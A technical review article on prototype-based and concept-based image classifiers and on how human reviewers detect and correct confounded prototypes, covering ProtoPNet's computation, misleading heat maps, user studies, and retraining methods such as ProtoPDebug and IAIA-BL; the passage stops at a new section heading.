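# Human feedback on learnt prototypes and concepts, and its effect on trust in high-stakes classifiers

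## How these classifiers decide, and what a person can change

A prototype-based classifier labels an input by comparing it with examples learnt from its training data. A concept-based classifier first estimates properties that people have names for, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the narrowing of a joint on an X-ray, and uses them to choose a label. Both kinds mostly handle images, and researchers build them because people can inspect very little of how an ordinary neural network reaches its output. A heat map drawn afterwards can suggest which pixels mattered, but it only approximates the computation. Prototype-based and concept-based classifiers compute the label from the examples or properties themselves, so a person who finds a bad one can remove it and change the output.

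That possibility appeals to people in medicine and other fields where a wrong label can have serious consequences. It also raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a person's corrections improve the classifier, and whether making them changes how that person feels about the classifier and uses it.

A prototype is a learnt vector (a list of numbers), tied to a training example or part of one, that the model compares with new inputs. A concept is a property that a person can name and that the model represents internally. A prototype may correspond to a concept, or to nothing that anyone would name. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) lists prototypes as one of several ways to represent a concept, but keeping the two terms separate is clearer.

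### From photograph to class score

Most work on prototypes starts from ProtoPNet, a network that Chen, Li and colleagues built to tell 200 species of bird apart (*This Looks Like That*, 2018). Each of its prototypes stands for part of an image, such as a bird's head, and is called a part-prototype.

The computation begins with an encoder, a convolutional neural network that turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 patches. Each of the 49 patches is a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version, and describes one area of the photograph. A prototype is a vector of the same length, so the network can measure the distance d between any patch and any prototype. It then converts the distance into an activation, the number that says how strongly the two match:

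act = log(d² + 1) − log(d² + ε)

Here ε is a small positive constant that keeps the second logarithm finite when the distance is zero. The activation grows as the distance shrinks, steeply near zero. With ε at 0.0001, a perfect match gives about 9.2 and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, but a squared distance of 1 gives only 0.7, so loose resemblances count for little.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the best match among the 49 patches. A head prototype therefore gives the same activation wherever the matching patch lies in the grid, and two heads give no higher activation than one.

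The last layer multiplies the activations by weights and adds the results into one score per class. Each bird species has ten prototypes. A prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other, and training later adjusts these weights. When Chen and colleagues ran a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker through the network, the species' head prototype had an activation of 6.499 and its wing prototype 4.392. Once weighted, both counted towards the red-bellied woodpecker score. The softmax function then turns the class scores into probabilities.

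Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together while the final weights stay fixed. The loss penalises misclassification. It also includes a term that pulls some patch of every training image towards a prototype of the image's own class, and another that pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other classes.

The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of the same class. Each prototype then equals the encoding of a patch from a real photograph, and a reviewer (the person who inspects the prototypes and gives feedback) can look at that patch. Moving the prototypes could make correct predictions wrong. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified set of final weights, that a correctly labelled image keeps its label if the moves are small enough and its top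 two class scores are far enough apart.

The third stage refits only the final weights, with a penalty that pushes negative weights towards zero, because "this is B because it does not look like A" is an awkward explanation. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) describes ProtoPNet's final weights as constrained to be positive, but the original training procedure shrinks negative weights without forbidding them.

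In the 2018 tests on birds, this design was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and it was slightly more accurate with two of the six encoders. However, Elhadri and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype models from 2019 to 2025, 42 of them on images alone, and still list uncompetitive accuracy among the reasons people prefer black boxes.

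A concept bottleneck model, as Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, has two functions. The first maps the image to a list of concept values, and the second computes the label from that list alone. For knee X-rays they used ten concepts that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing; for birds they used 112 attributes. Because every concept is named in advance, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an imaging artefact can overwrite that value, and the model recomputes the grade. Replacing a predicted concept value is called an intervention. Training requires images annotated with concepts as well as labels, whereas ProtoPNet needs only the labels. Koh and colleagues caution that if the model predicts a concept badly, its internal value need not correspond to the real property, and there is little reason to expect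 a sensible result from editing it.

### Confounds and the blue square

A confound is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't a valid reason for it. If most X-rays of sick patients come from one hospital that stamps its films, the stamp predicts sickness, and training rewards the network for using it. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), who worked on images of plants, call such behaviour "Clever Hans"-like, after the horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its questioner's body language.

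In a part-prototype network, a confound can only affect the output if some prototype responds to it, which makes these models attractive to debug. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, give as examples text printed on lung X-rays and patches of sky, sea and foliage behind the subject. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a case from skin images in which one prototype stands for coloured patches that appear only in photographs of benign lesions. Accuracy on test images from the same source will not reveal these confounds, because they are present there too and still predict the correct label.

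Bontempelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a blue square pasted onto every training photograph of one seabird, the crested auklet. Their network labels other birds as auklets when the square is present and misses real auklets when it is absent. A two-class example with invented numbers makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Class A has the prototypes "head A" and "blue square", and class B has "head B" and "wing B". The final weights have their starting values, 1 and −0.5. The new photograph shows a class B bird and has a blue square in the corner.

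| Prototype | Activation | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| head A | 1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| blue square | 5 | +5 | −2.5 |
| head B | 3 | −1.5 | +3 |
| wing B | 2 | −1 | +2 |
| Total | | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Class A wins with a softmax probability of about 82%, although nearly everything about the bird itself supports B. The square adds 5 to the total for A, the wrong class, and subtracts 2.5 from the total for B, the right one. Deleting the square's row changes the totals to −1.5 for A and 4.5 for B, so B wins with a probability above 99%.

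Deletion will not always work as well in practice as it does here. Class A now has only the "head A" prototype, so the classifier must recognise real class A birds from that prototype alone. If "head A" is a poor prototype, the reviewer has replaced one kind of error with another. Deletion also leaves the encoder unchanged. Later retraining on the same photographs can cause a relapse, the return of a rejected confound, because training on them still favours a square prototype.

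### The corrections open to a reviewer

A reviewer can change the classifier in several ways, of which deleting a prototype is the bluntest. They differ in what the reviewer has to do, and more in how deeply they change the classifier.

| Operation | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Mark image regions that should not count | Encoder and prototypes, through retraining; the final weights too, after a refit |
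| Reject a prototype by deleting it | The prototype and its final weights; the encoder stays the same |
| Reject a prototype and retrain against it | Encoder, prototypes and final weights |
| Keep a good prototype | Nothing by itself; during retraining it protects what the encoder and prototypes already capture |
| Rename a prototype | Only the text that people read |
| Merge two prototypes that duplicate each other | Prototypes and final weights |
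| Add a prototype or concept | A new vector and new final weights; also the encoder, if its output does not yet separate the new property |
| Correct a concept in one case | A single prediction |

Marking regions is the oldest of these methods for images. The annotator draws a mask over the pixels that should be irrelevant, and an extra term in the loss penalises the model for relying on them. Bontempelli and colleagues object that each mask applies to only one image, so the annotator must draw many. A verdict on a prototype applies across images, since the blue square is irrelevant in every photograph where it appears. Their method, ProtoPDebug, retrains the model using "forget" and "keep" verdicts. The annotator must still specify which classes a verdict applies to, because snow is a fair clue for the class "winter" but a bad one for telling wolves from dogs.

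Adding prototypes is the least developed operation for part-prototype models. Elhadri and colleagues list it among the things future systems should offer experts, along with removing prototypes and adjusting their weights. Some related designs already let users add concepts. *Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021) describes a network, trained on simple geometric shapes, in which a user can forbid a concept, require it for a chosen set of images, or assign a new one to a free slot.

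The idea of correcting a model's reasons as well as its answers predates these networks. In *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008) gave people a program that sorted email into folders and showed the keywords behind each choice. Users could add keywords, delete them or raise their weight. The researchers called this rich feedback and compared the resulting classifiers with a baseline that learnt only from the correct folders.

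Rich feedback beat the baseline for 60% of the 30 participants whose data survived, with individual results ranging from a gain of 54 percentage points to a loss of 46. Averaged over the per-person figures that Stumpf and colleagues print, accuracy rose only from 28.8% to 30.1%. The participants put messages in the same folder as the original owner only 64.2% of the time, which is a reason for caution about human reviewers. We can infer little about modern image models from these figures, because the study used a small, unstable text classifier trained on very few examples, but corrections may still make a model worse. Elhadri and colleagues warn that feedback can lower accuracy when the features that help the model do not match human intuition.

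*Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) identifies the next step as explanatory debugging, a set of design principles for such exchanges. The system should show its reasons faithfully without overwhelming the user, make every change easy to undo, and always act on feedback, because people stop giving it when nothing happens.

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) turned this into a general training loop. The model picks an example, predicts a label and shows an explanation, and the user corrects whichever is wrong. When the prediction is right for the wrong reasons, a label alone cannot correct the model, so the user marks the parts of the input that should not have mattered. The method then makes copies of the example that vary those parts but keep the same label, adds them to the training data, and refits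 the model.

To test the correction step, Teso and Kersting added a grey patch to a corner of each of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. The patch's shade indicated the label in the training images but was random in the test images. Without corrections, the network scored 98% on the training images and 48% on the test images. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised the test score to 82%, and adding five raised it to 86%. A program that knew exactly which pixels were the confound simulated the feedback, so the result shows what a perfect reviewer could achieve, but not how close a real person would come.

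Their explanations also came from a separate tool that approximates the model's behaviour around one input. In a prototype or concept model, the reviewer judges the same parts that produce the score. This removes the error from approximation, but the reviewer can still misjudge those parts.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Besides accuracy, Teso and Kersting wanted to improve trust. They borrow from psychology the view that people's trust in a machine depends on whether they find it competent, understand it, and can steer it when something goes wrong. Feedback on explanations should help people understand and steer it. The claim that such feedback builds trust has been popular since, often with little evidence. For example, Elhadri and colleagues write "we believe" that adaptable prototype models would increase user trust, but cite no experiment.

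Part of the trouble is that "trust" covers three different things. Suppose a dermatologist uses a skin-lesion classifier that has a prototype for coloured patches like the one described above. Her trust is an attitude, which she reports on a questionnaire by rating the classifier six out of seven for dependability. Her reliance is what she does in the clinic, where she follows its advice in nine cases out of ten, and this can be counted without asking her. Trustworthiness is a property of the classifier. It leans towards "benign" whenever a coloured patch is in the frame, so it is not trustworthy on those photographs, and neither her questionnaire nor her habits can reveal this.

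If the clinician finds and rejects the patch prototype, and the correction holds, the classifier becomes more trustworthy. She may well trust it less, though, because she has just learnt that it was calling lesions harmless because of a sticker. Her reliance on it could rise or fall, or stay the same because her waiting room is full. Schramowski and colleagues write that interaction encourages trust or, where appropriate, discourages it. In a small questionnaire by Teso and Kersting, trust did fall when the explanations stayed wrong. A rise in trust after feedback is good only if the classifier is trustworthy enough to justify it.

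## Finding the prototypes that need correction

A dermatologist can reject a prototype for coloured patches only if she finds it among all the others and realises what it responds to, and neither is easy. ProtoPNet's bird classifier has 2,000 prototypes, so a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each needs nearly 17 hours, and most of that time may go on harmless ones. For a user study in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), the researchers pasted confounding patches onto training photographs of birds. They then deliberately picked a network that did much better on its training images than on new ones, a sign that it relied on the patches. Even though they knew what to look for, they found only 27 clearly confounded prototypes among 1,509.

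### What the reviewer looks at

The reviewer first looks at the source image, the training photograph that supplied the prototype's vector. The reviewer needs to see the whole photograph, because a cropped square of brown texture could be plumage or bark. The software overlays an attribution map, a heat map of the image regions that the prototype's activation depends on, and often draws a box around the hottest area.

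One image isn't enough to show what a prototype stands for. A red wing in front of a branch could stand for redness, wings, feathers or branches. The reviewer therefore also checks what the other training patches that most activate the prototype have in common. When Chen and colleagues did this for three prototypes, they found heads of black-footed albatrosses, yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers, and the feet of a gull. They write that a prototype's nearest patches generally share one meaning. In the study with pasted patches, the researchers called a prototype clearly confounded only if its box lay entirely on a pasted patch and its three most similar training patches were also pasted ones.

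The reviewer also needs to know how much each prototype affects the predictions. A background prototype whose final weight is near zero can wait, because it barely affects any class score. It makes sense to sort prototypes by their largest contributions as well as their average ones, because a prototype for a hospital stamp may contribute almost nothing on most X-rays but decide the label on the few that carry the stamp.

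Many designs show only the ten prototypes that activate most strongly for a given image. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) tested whether ten are enough by removing all the others and checking whether the predicted label changed. ProtoPNet kept most of its labels. ProtoPool, a later design in which classes share prototypes, kept only 12% of its labels with ten prototypes and 39% with 100 of its 202. Someone who traces a ProtoPool error through the top ten will usually miss part of the cause.

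### Why a heat map can mislead

To draw a heat map, ProtoPNet's software stretches a prototype's 49 activations, one for each grid cell, over the whole photograph and smooths between them. Each activation covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map looks much sharper than it is. The map also places each activation over the pixels beneath its grid cell, although the activation depends on a wider area. Each layer of the encoder mixes in information from neighbouring areas, and by the last layer a cell's vector may depend on the entire photograph.

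Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, used a deletion test to measure how inaccurate the stretched maps are. They blanked out the pixels that a map marked as most important, up to 2% of the image, and recalculated the activation, which should fall sharply if the map is right. They ran the test on ProtoPNet and on ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, the stretched map was close to useless, as the activation averaged 98% of its original value over the range of deletions. The average fell to 77% when they instead deleted the pixels marked by prototype relevance propagation, a method that traces the activation back through the encoder to the pixels. The gap was smaller for a ProtoPNet trained on photographs cropped to the bird, at 39%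 with the stretched map and 31% with relevance propagation, probably because the bird fills the frame and even an imprecise map marks part of it.

This matters to a reviewer looking for background prototypes. On the stretched maps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to lie on the background, compared with 0.5%, a single prototype, on the maps from relevance propagation. A reviewer who removed every prototype that seemed to lie on the background in the standard display would have discarded about a third of them unnecessarily. Imprecise maps can also cause the opposite error. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's maps hid a real confound.

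Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether the box contains everything the prototype depends on. They left every pixel inside it unchanged and altered the rest of the image to lower the activation. If the box contained everything, the activation would not change, but in one example it fell by 75%. These are worst-case alterations, so they show that the surroundings can matter, but not how much they usually do. Sacha and colleagues also propose a training method in which the network processes each image twice, once whole and once with everything outside the active region masked, and the loss penalises any difference between the two activation maps. This made the boxes more reliable in all four designs they tried, although the second pass lengthened training by about 40%.

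Drawing a rectangle adds another error. Davoodi and colleagues show a heat map that covers irrelevant background, while the rectangle around it includes part of the subject and makes a bad prototype look good. They outlined the hottest area instead, an easy improvement for anyone building a review tool. Elhadri and colleagues add that a large rectangle makes confirmation bias more likely, because reviewers can always find what they expect somewhere inside it.

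Prototypes still need checking when a model uses a newer encoder. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two example photographs in which the four most active prototypes of a plain ProtoPNet fall mostly on the background, even though the network is built on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. Two photographs are weak evidence, and given the results of the deletion tests, some of the error may come from the map rather than the model.

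### Matches that make no sense to a human eye

Even a perfect map would only show the reviewer where the model found a match. Two patches can have nearly identical vectors without looking alike. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with two experiments on ProtoPNet's bird classifier.

In one, they took correctly classified photographs and changed the pixel values by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, to move a prototype's best match elsewhere in the image. In their best-known example, a head prototype matches the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, while the label stays correct. In a systematic test on 200 photographs, they tried to move the best match of each of the five most active prototypes. They succeeded with at least one prototype on 99.5% of the photographs with one encoder and 93.0% with another.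 Training on altered images cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but test accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with the first encoder and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the second.

The other experiment revealed a more worrying problem, because it could arise by accident in a clinic, where carefully crafted noise is unlikely. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. The networks learnt to use these traces as a clue to the species. They scored 80% to 82% on test photographs treated in the same way, but only 45% to 50% on the originals. In the examples shown, activations dropped sharply without the compression, although the two versions of each photograph looked the same.

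A reviewer inspecting one of these prototypes might well see a bird's head in the right place in every example and approve the prototype. Hospitals that store their scans at different quality settings could create the same confound. Hoffmann and colleagues largely restored accuracy by compressing a random half of the images during training, after which the networks scored 76% to 78% on the originals. But someone would first have to suspect compression, and the prototypes show no sign of it.

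Davoodi and colleagues tested how often ordinary matches, with no tampering, look right to people. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and used images of birds, cars and animals such as cats and wolves. The workers saw two prototypes from different designs and chose the better one, "Both" or "None". In a separate task, they made the same choice between two pairs, each showing a prototype and the region it matched in a new image. The table gives the share that workers accepted for four of the designs. TesNet is a variant of ProtoPNet that compares vectors by projection instead of distance.

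| Design | Prototype acceptable by itself | Match in a new image looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |

The right-hand column matters more to a reviewer. Almost every TesNet prototype looks sensible, but fewer than half of the matches do. Davoodi and colleagues explain that a poor match can still give the right label if it is closer than the matches for other classes. Their TesNet with one prototype for each of seven animal classes reached about 88% accuracy, although its matches looked very unlike the prototypes. A reviewer should therefore check a prototype's matches on new images before approving it, because its nearest training patches are its best matches.

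### Whether people notice errors and confounds

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. They ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, covering ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two heat-map methods. They used bird species and hid the names so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

Kim and colleagues showed participants a single prediction with its explanation and asked them to judge whether it was correct. With ProtoPNet's explanations, participants believed 73.2% of the right predictions, but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. In a second task, participants saw four candidate species, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought correct. Their accuracy was 54.5% with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. For this second task, the study used only images that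 the two prototype models had classified correctly, so the results leave out the misclassified images, which a reviewer most needs to catch. For GradCAM, a heat-map method for ordinary networks, the study included both correctly and incorrectly classified images. Participants' accuracy was 71.2% when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, which is about as good as guessing.

Participants also overrated their understanding of the methods. Across the studies, they rated it 3.8 on average, just short of "good", and lowered this to 3.5 after seeing their scores.

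Davoodi and colleagues object to several features of this design, including its fine-grained rating scales, its rectangles and the absence of activation values. In their own test, participants saw the ten most active prototypes with their relative activations and class numbers, and guessed which class the model had chosen. For ProtoPNet they were right 96.0% of the time. This result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' because the two studies tested different tasks. Davoodi and colleagues asked people to add up the evidence, which is easy when the display contains the numbers, and they kept only images for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the decision. Kim and colleagues asked people to judge whether the evidence was any good, which is harder and is what a reviewer has to do.

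*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a study in which two groups of 25 people tried to predict what a simulated racing car would do. Those who saw prototypes were better at predicting its failures but did not report more confidence overall. This is encouraging because one would want that combination in a reviewer, but the study was small and its prototypes stood for driving situations.

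Unlike these experiments, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) asked people to find a confound that nobody had mentioned. The researchers trained some models on images with an added confound (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) so that adding it to a new image would usually change the predicted label. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some of them knew that there might be a confound.

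There were three kinds of explanation: a heat map, a score for how far predictions depended on concepts chosen beforehand, and a ranking of the most influential training images. A control group saw only predictions. Among people who had not been warned about possible confounds, the control group gave the faulty model a median rating of 4, and the groups that saw explanations each gave it a lukewarm 3. Those who saw the influential training images also gave the sound model a 3, so their caution had little to do with the fault. Only the people who had been warned and saw the concept scores rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2.

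In computational tests on X-rays and dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues also found that heat maps highlighted the tag in images even when the model did not use it. Background blur was hard to detect with heat maps or concept scores, even for someone checking for it.

These were explanations of ordinary networks, and prototypes might do better. Users of concept scores have to think of the hospital tag before they can test for it, but a tag with its own prototype will appear in the list even if nobody suspected it. This is an advantage in principle, but the study did not test it, and it would not help with blur or compression, which leave nothing obvious to see in a patch. Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion about ordinary networks is also open to dispute. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of scoring explanation methods and argues that some may be effective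 at detecting unknown confounds.

### Making prototypes easier to read

The simplest aid is to show more examples. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) build this into the model in *This Looks Like Those*, where each prototype corresponds to several training patches instead of one, so a reader can see, for instance, that all of them are the same shade of blue. They report accuracy comparable to the original networks. Elhadri and colleagues consider the extra patches only a partial solution, because the reader must still work out what they have in common. They mention a newer design, LucidPPN, that separates out the role of colour but leaves shape and texture unexplained.

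Text labels could save the reader that work. In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 writes a short name and description for each of a language model's prototypes, mainly from summaries of the passages that activate the prototype most and from the words it makes more likely. The paper presents these labels only as lightweight summaries of surface behaviour. Vision-language models could label image prototypes too, but those labels would call for even more caution. Given a row of compressed bird heads, a model would presumably write "bird head", and a reviewer who reads that plausible name may look less carefully at the patches.

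### Setting up the review

Three examples are too few to show a reviewer what a prototype responds to. *Tell me why* (2025) drew 50 random samples for each prototype from the images where it had affected the prediction, and counted how many fell into the most common category. One prototype showed a bird's breast in every sample, but another showed people in only 82%. Three random examples of the second prototype will all show people about 55% of the time, and the reviewer will not suspect another meaning. With ten examples, the chance drops to about 14%. The most active patches are probably less varied than random ones and would reveal the other meaning even less often, so a good display should include both kinds. A tool can also save time by choosing which prototypes to show. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows people only the prototypes whose patches differ most from one another.

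Reviewers should also be able to answer "cannot tell". When Davoodi and colleagues made workers choose between two matches, the workers chose ProtoPNet's 64.5% of the time. When they could also answer "Both" or "None", they accepted only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches, so the forced choice had recorded many poor matches as preferences. But "None" is still a judgement, and a reviewer who can't work out what a prototype stands for has no basis for making one. In *Personalized Interpretability*, the 54 participants could at least label a patch "Something Else" if it fitted neither of the two concepts they had identified. After a "cannot tell", the software could show more examples or pass the prototype to a colleague, which is safer than deleting it on a guess.

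A reviewer's understanding of a prototype can also be checked before acting on their verdict. *DisParQ* (2026) gave 120 people a test that could be used for this. Each participant saw examples of a prototype next to a new image with four lettered regions, and had to pick the region where the model would locate the prototype. A reviewer who keeps picking the wrong region has misread the prototype, even if they are confident in their verdict.

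Bontempelli and colleagues specify only that "a sufficiently expert annotator" should judge the prototypes. Most of the evidence comes from crowd workers and images that anyone can understand. Davoodi and colleagues chose their images because they were easy to understand, and admitted only workers who got all seven practice questions right. Kim and colleagues call for tests with domain experts, and *Tell me why* calls for a study that reflects real clinical workflows.

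Finding faulty prototypes in medical image classifiers probably requires two kinds of knowledge. A radiologist can see that a prototype represents a text tag instead of a joint, and knows that the tag has no bearing on arthritis. But she may not know that one hospital compressed its files or used a different scanner. The person who assembled the data might know that without being able to read an X-ray. It would be sensible for both to review the prototypes.

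## Rejecting prototypes and retraining the model

If the reviewers delete a confounded prototype and continue training, one of the remaining prototypes can learn the same confound. An engineer could prevent this by freezing the remaining prototypes and refitting only the final weights, but Bontempelli and colleagues explain that this usually produces a poor classifier. If a confound predicts the training labels almost perfectly, training does little to make the other prototypes useful.

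Bontempelli and colleagues illustrate this with a network that classifies five bird species, after pasting coloured squares onto the training photographs of three of them. Each species had two prototypes. In one species both had learnt the square, so deleting them would have left the network with no prototypes for recognising that species. They then added a loss term that encourages the prototypes of a species to differ. One prototype still learnt the square, and the other responded to something irrelevant.

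Feedback therefore has to change what the network learns during retraining. Researchers have tried three forms of it.

| Feedback | What the reviewer supplies | What training does with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel masks | An outline of the relevant area in each image | Penalises the model for using anything outside the outline | Drawing image by image, often by a specialist |
| Verdicts | "Forget" or "keep" for the patches that a prototype matches best | Pushes prototypes away from forbidden patches and towards kept ones | Reviewing the prototypes again after every retraining |
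| Ratings | A score from 1 to 5 for a sample of matches | Trains a second network to predict the scores, then moves or replaces low-scoring prototypes | Several raters for each of a few hundred matches, once |

### Masks over irrelevant pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced the "right for the right reasons" loss in 2017, for neural networks in general. The annotator gives each image a mask m, which is 1 at every pixel that may count and 0 at every pixel that should not. The method then computes the input gradient g, which measures how much the predicted probability would change if each pixel changed slightly. Training adds this term to the usual loss:

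L = (1/N) Σ ‖(1 − m) ⊙ g‖²

N is the number of images, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel. Because 1 − m is zero wherever the mask is 1, only the irrelevant pixels contribute to the penalty. For example, suppose an image has three pixels, one on a bird's wing, one on a blue square and one on a branch, with gradients of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The mask is 1, 0, 0, so the penalty is 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26. Training can lower the penalty only by making the prediction less sensitive to the square and the branch.

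*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to a version of ProtoPNet for mammograms. The model classifies the margin of a breast mass, where the lump meets the surrounding tissue, as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct or spiculated (spiky). It then estimates the probability of cancer from its scores for the three types. A plain ProtoPNet had done well on the validation images, but it based its predictions on medically irrelevant regions.

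A radiologist on the team then marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images. The new loss term penalises prototypes of the correct margin type for activating outside the marked area, and prototypes of the other types for activating anywhere in the image. The annotation work also included rectangles that radiologists had drawn around every mass in the data set, which the loss treats as coarse masks. Each training step combined 75 images that had only a rectangle with 10 that had a detailed outline.

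The finished model had 11 prototypes and classified 83% of 78 test images correctly (95% confidence interval 75% to 92%). Barnett and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary network trained on the same data. They had excluded 620 of the 1,136 images. Most of the excluded images showed masses with obscured margins, which are a poor guide to whether a mass is malignant.

The test images came from the same health system as the training images, so accuracy alone cannot show whether the model still used confounds. To check this, the team defined a measure called activation precision or attribution precision, which later papers also use. It is the share of the hottest 5% of pixels in a prototype's heat map that falls inside the area marked as relevant.

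Both the measure and the loss depend on the stretched heat map, which Xu-Darme and colleagues found unreliable. A network could learn to place its activation over the lesion while still using the tissue around it. High attribution precision is encouraging, but it cannot rule this out.

### Verdicts on prototypes

In ProtoPDebug, the method of Bontempelli and colleagues, the reviewer judges patches instead of drawing masks. Each round has five steps.

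1. For every prototype, the software finds the training images that activate it most (five for birds, ten for X-rays) and highlights the matching patch in each.
2. The reviewer marks each patch as one to forbid, one to remember, or one to skip.
3. The software cuts out the box that holds 95% of the prototype's activation, runs the cut-out through the encoder, and adds the resulting vector to a forbidden set or a valid set. The reviewer decides whether a ban applies to one class or to all.
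4. The network trains again with two additional loss terms, one for each set.
5. The reviewer inspects the new prototypes, and the process ends when no confounds are left.

In the code that Bontempelli and colleagues released, the third step is partly manual. The reviewer has to extract the chosen patches and save them in the right folder, so a clinic would need better software.

The forgetting loss looks at each class y in turn. It finds the prototype p of that class and the forbidden patch f that match most strongly, and averages these worst cases over the C classes:

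L_forget = (1/C) Σ_y max act(p, f)

The activation formula determines how strongly this loss pushes a prototype away from a forbidden patch. With ε at 0.0001, increasing the squared distance between them from 0.01 to 1 cuts the prototype's activation from about 4.6 to 0.7. Bontempelli and colleagues used an ε of 0.00000001 in this loss, which barely changes the activation at these distances but doubles it for a perfect match, from 9.2 to 18.4.

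In their experiments on birds, the forgetting loss had a weight of 100. With five classes, the move from 0.01 to 1 therefore lowers the total loss by 100 × 3.9 / 5, or about 78, whereas the classification loss on an image is below 0.7 whenever the correct class gets more than half the probability. Training will therefore move a prototype away from a forbidden patch even if this greatly reduces accuracy on the confounded photographs.

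The loss is effective at moving a prototype off a forbidden patch, but its push weakens quickly with distance. The loss is about 200 times as steep at a squared distance of 0.01 from the patch as at 1, so it has little influence on where the prototype goes next. If another part of the background also predicts the class, the prototype may settle there.

The remembering loss does the reverse for the patches k that the reviewer wants to keep. It finds the weakest match in each class and rewards the network for strengthening it:

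L_remember = −(1/C) Σ_y min act(p, k)

The minimum runs over prototypes as well as patches. Taken literally, this would pull every prototype of a class towards every kept patch, so keeping both a head and a wing would draw the two prototypes together. Bontempelli and colleagues used this loss only for X-rays, with a weight of just 0.01.

They also froze ProtoPNet's pretrained encoder so that retraining would mainly change the prototypes. They switched off projection, which replaces each prototype with a real training patch, because it tended to pull prototypes back towards the confounds. But projection guarantees that the patch a reviewer sees is the prototype itself. Without it, the reviewer sees only the nearest training patches, which may not closely match the prototype. If projection is restored after the correction, the prototypes would need another review.

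Users can make similar corrections to text classifiers. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (2021) describes iProto-TREX, a classifier that explains its output by showing similar sentences from its training data. Users can remove or replace a bad prototype. In a sentiment classification example, the explanation is "They literally treat you like you are bothering them" before user feedback and the plainer "They offer a bad service" afterwards. Bontempelli and colleagues point out that a rejected prototype may return after retraining because iProto-TREX has no forgetting loss, and they suggest adding their own.

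### Three verdicts against a full set of masks

The coloured squares also allowed a controlled comparison of verdicts and masks. Each of the three affected species had its own colour, the squares appeared at random positions, and the test photographs had none. ProtoPDebug received three forbidden patches, one per colour. The mask method, IAIA-BL, received either three masks or masks for 5%, 20% or 100% of the training images. The experimenters knew where the squares were, so they simulated the feedback, and both methods had it from the start of training.

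Bontempelli and colleagues scored the networks with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of photographs the network labels as a species that do show it) and recall (the share of that species' photographs that the network finds). With three masks, IAIA-BL scored no higher on the test photographs than a network with no corrections. It improved with more masks, but even with one for every training image it scored lower than a ProtoPNet trained on photographs without squares. ProtoPDebug matched that ProtoPNet with its three verdicts.

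This saves a lot of labour, but the task suited verdicts unusually well. All squares of one colour look alike, so one cut-out represents them all. Foliage varies much more, and a reviewer might have to forbid many patches to cover it. The results for masks also depend on the weight of the mask loss. Bontempelli and colleagues tried four weights and kept the one that scored best on the test photographs, which if anything favoured IAIA-BL. However, they write that other weights gave inconsistent results.

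A mask that outlines the bird excludes everything else in the photograph, including confounds that nobody has noticed, whereas a reviewer's verdict excludes only what the reviewer has seen. This comparison hardly shows that advantage, but ProtoPDebug did sometimes learn to use the water behind the birds, which was not on its forbidden list.

### Ordinary people as reviewers

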